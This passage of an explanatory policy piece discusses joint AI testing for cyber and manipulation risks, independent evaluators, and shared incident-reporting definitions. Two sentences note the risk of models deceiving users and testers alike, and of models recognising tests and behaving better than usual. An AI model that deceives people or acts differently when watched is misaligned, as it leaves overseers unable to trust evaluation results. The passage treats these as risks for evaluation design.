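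Shared testing would ease the competition between the two agendas. Much of the work is getting secure access to a model, agreeing on terms and learning how the model behaves. If this preparation took six days, a cyber test four and a manipulation test three, two separate teams would need 19 days of work in total (10 and 9), while a joint team could do both tests in 13. The joint team could also look for problems that belong to both agendas, such as a model that deceives its users and its testers in similar ways.

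The saving would be smaller in practice because the tests are different. Evaluators can run a cyber test on computers overnight, but a good manipulation test needs hundreds or thousands of people to talk with the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual, which would make both kinds of result unreliable.

Independent testing matters as much as efficiency. The UN panel notes that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and choose much of what governments see, so confidence in safety depends largely on their goodwill. In medicine and aviation, by contrast, the panel says outsiders assess the product. Companies have little reason to publicise either that a chatbot misleads voters or that an agent can break into a bank's systems. An outside tester with the right to publish would help with both.

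Incident reporting is the other duty that could serve both agendas, and it has wide support. At the Security Council meeting, Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for fast and accurate reporting. In Geneva, Costa Rica proposed that countries agree on shared terms and compatible incident reports before the 2027 Dialogue, according to UN Transcripts' *Thematic discussion 3*.

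Agreeing on terms will be hard. Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys told the same session that his company had tried to use AI to match up different countries' rules, and found that the same word could carry different requirements. He said "transparency" in an international technical standard meant that a company could explain its model's behaviour, while in the EU's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence. "Incident" could easily cause the same problem, because California's definition excludes a break-in that hurts nobody, while Europe's code includes it.

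A definition that covered information harms would also need a minimum threshold. The UN panel estimates that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. If one user in a million received a falsehood that the company had to report, regulators would get more than 1,000 reports a week and would probably stop reading them. A better rule might cover only covert influence campaigns and false voting instructions that reach many people, such as the wrong ballot deadlines Grok gave in 2024.

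AI companies can't see what people do with a small model on a private laptop, so the duty to report a deepfake of a candidate would have to fall on the platform that carried it.
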